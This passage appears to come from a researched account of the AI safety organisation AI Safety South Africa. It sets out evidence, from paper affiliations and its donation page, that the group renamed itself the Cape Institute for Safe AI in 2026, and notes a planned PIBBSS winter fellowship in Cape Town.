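AISSA has almost certainly changed its name to the Cape Institute for Safe AI, probably between late July 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation still used the old name, and early November. Ebead and Formanek listed the new name among their affiliations in that November paper, whereas Formanek's affiliation in the Habermolt paper in May had been AI Safety South Africa. The heading of the organisation's donation page also changed, from AI Safety South Africa in May to *Cape Institute for Safe AI* by 8 November, while the description of the work and the host, Ashgro, stayed the same. No public announcement gives a reason or an exact date.

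The new name drops the reference to the whole country, which the organisation had adopted only in 2025. The word "Institute" may suggest a larger role for research alongside the courses, which would fit with the fellowship and the Challenge Fund grant. However, the donation page still describes an organisation for developing talent in Southern Africa.

PIBBSS has also chosen Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, which will be its first fellowship in the Southern Hemisphere. It is planned for November 2026 to February 2027 with about twenty researchers, twice as many as AISSA hosted. The call for applications mentions neither Hyams nor AISSA, so it is not known whether either is involved. Still, PIBBSS was an early partner, and its plan to return with a larger group is some evidence for Hyams's case for the city. No second cooperative AI fellowship or other courses for 2027 have been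 publicly announced under either of AISSA's names.

At the start of December 2026, Hyams's Manifund profile still listed them as founder and executive director of AI Safety South Africa. They most likely hold the same post under the organisation's new name and have not updated the profile, although no current staff list confirms this.
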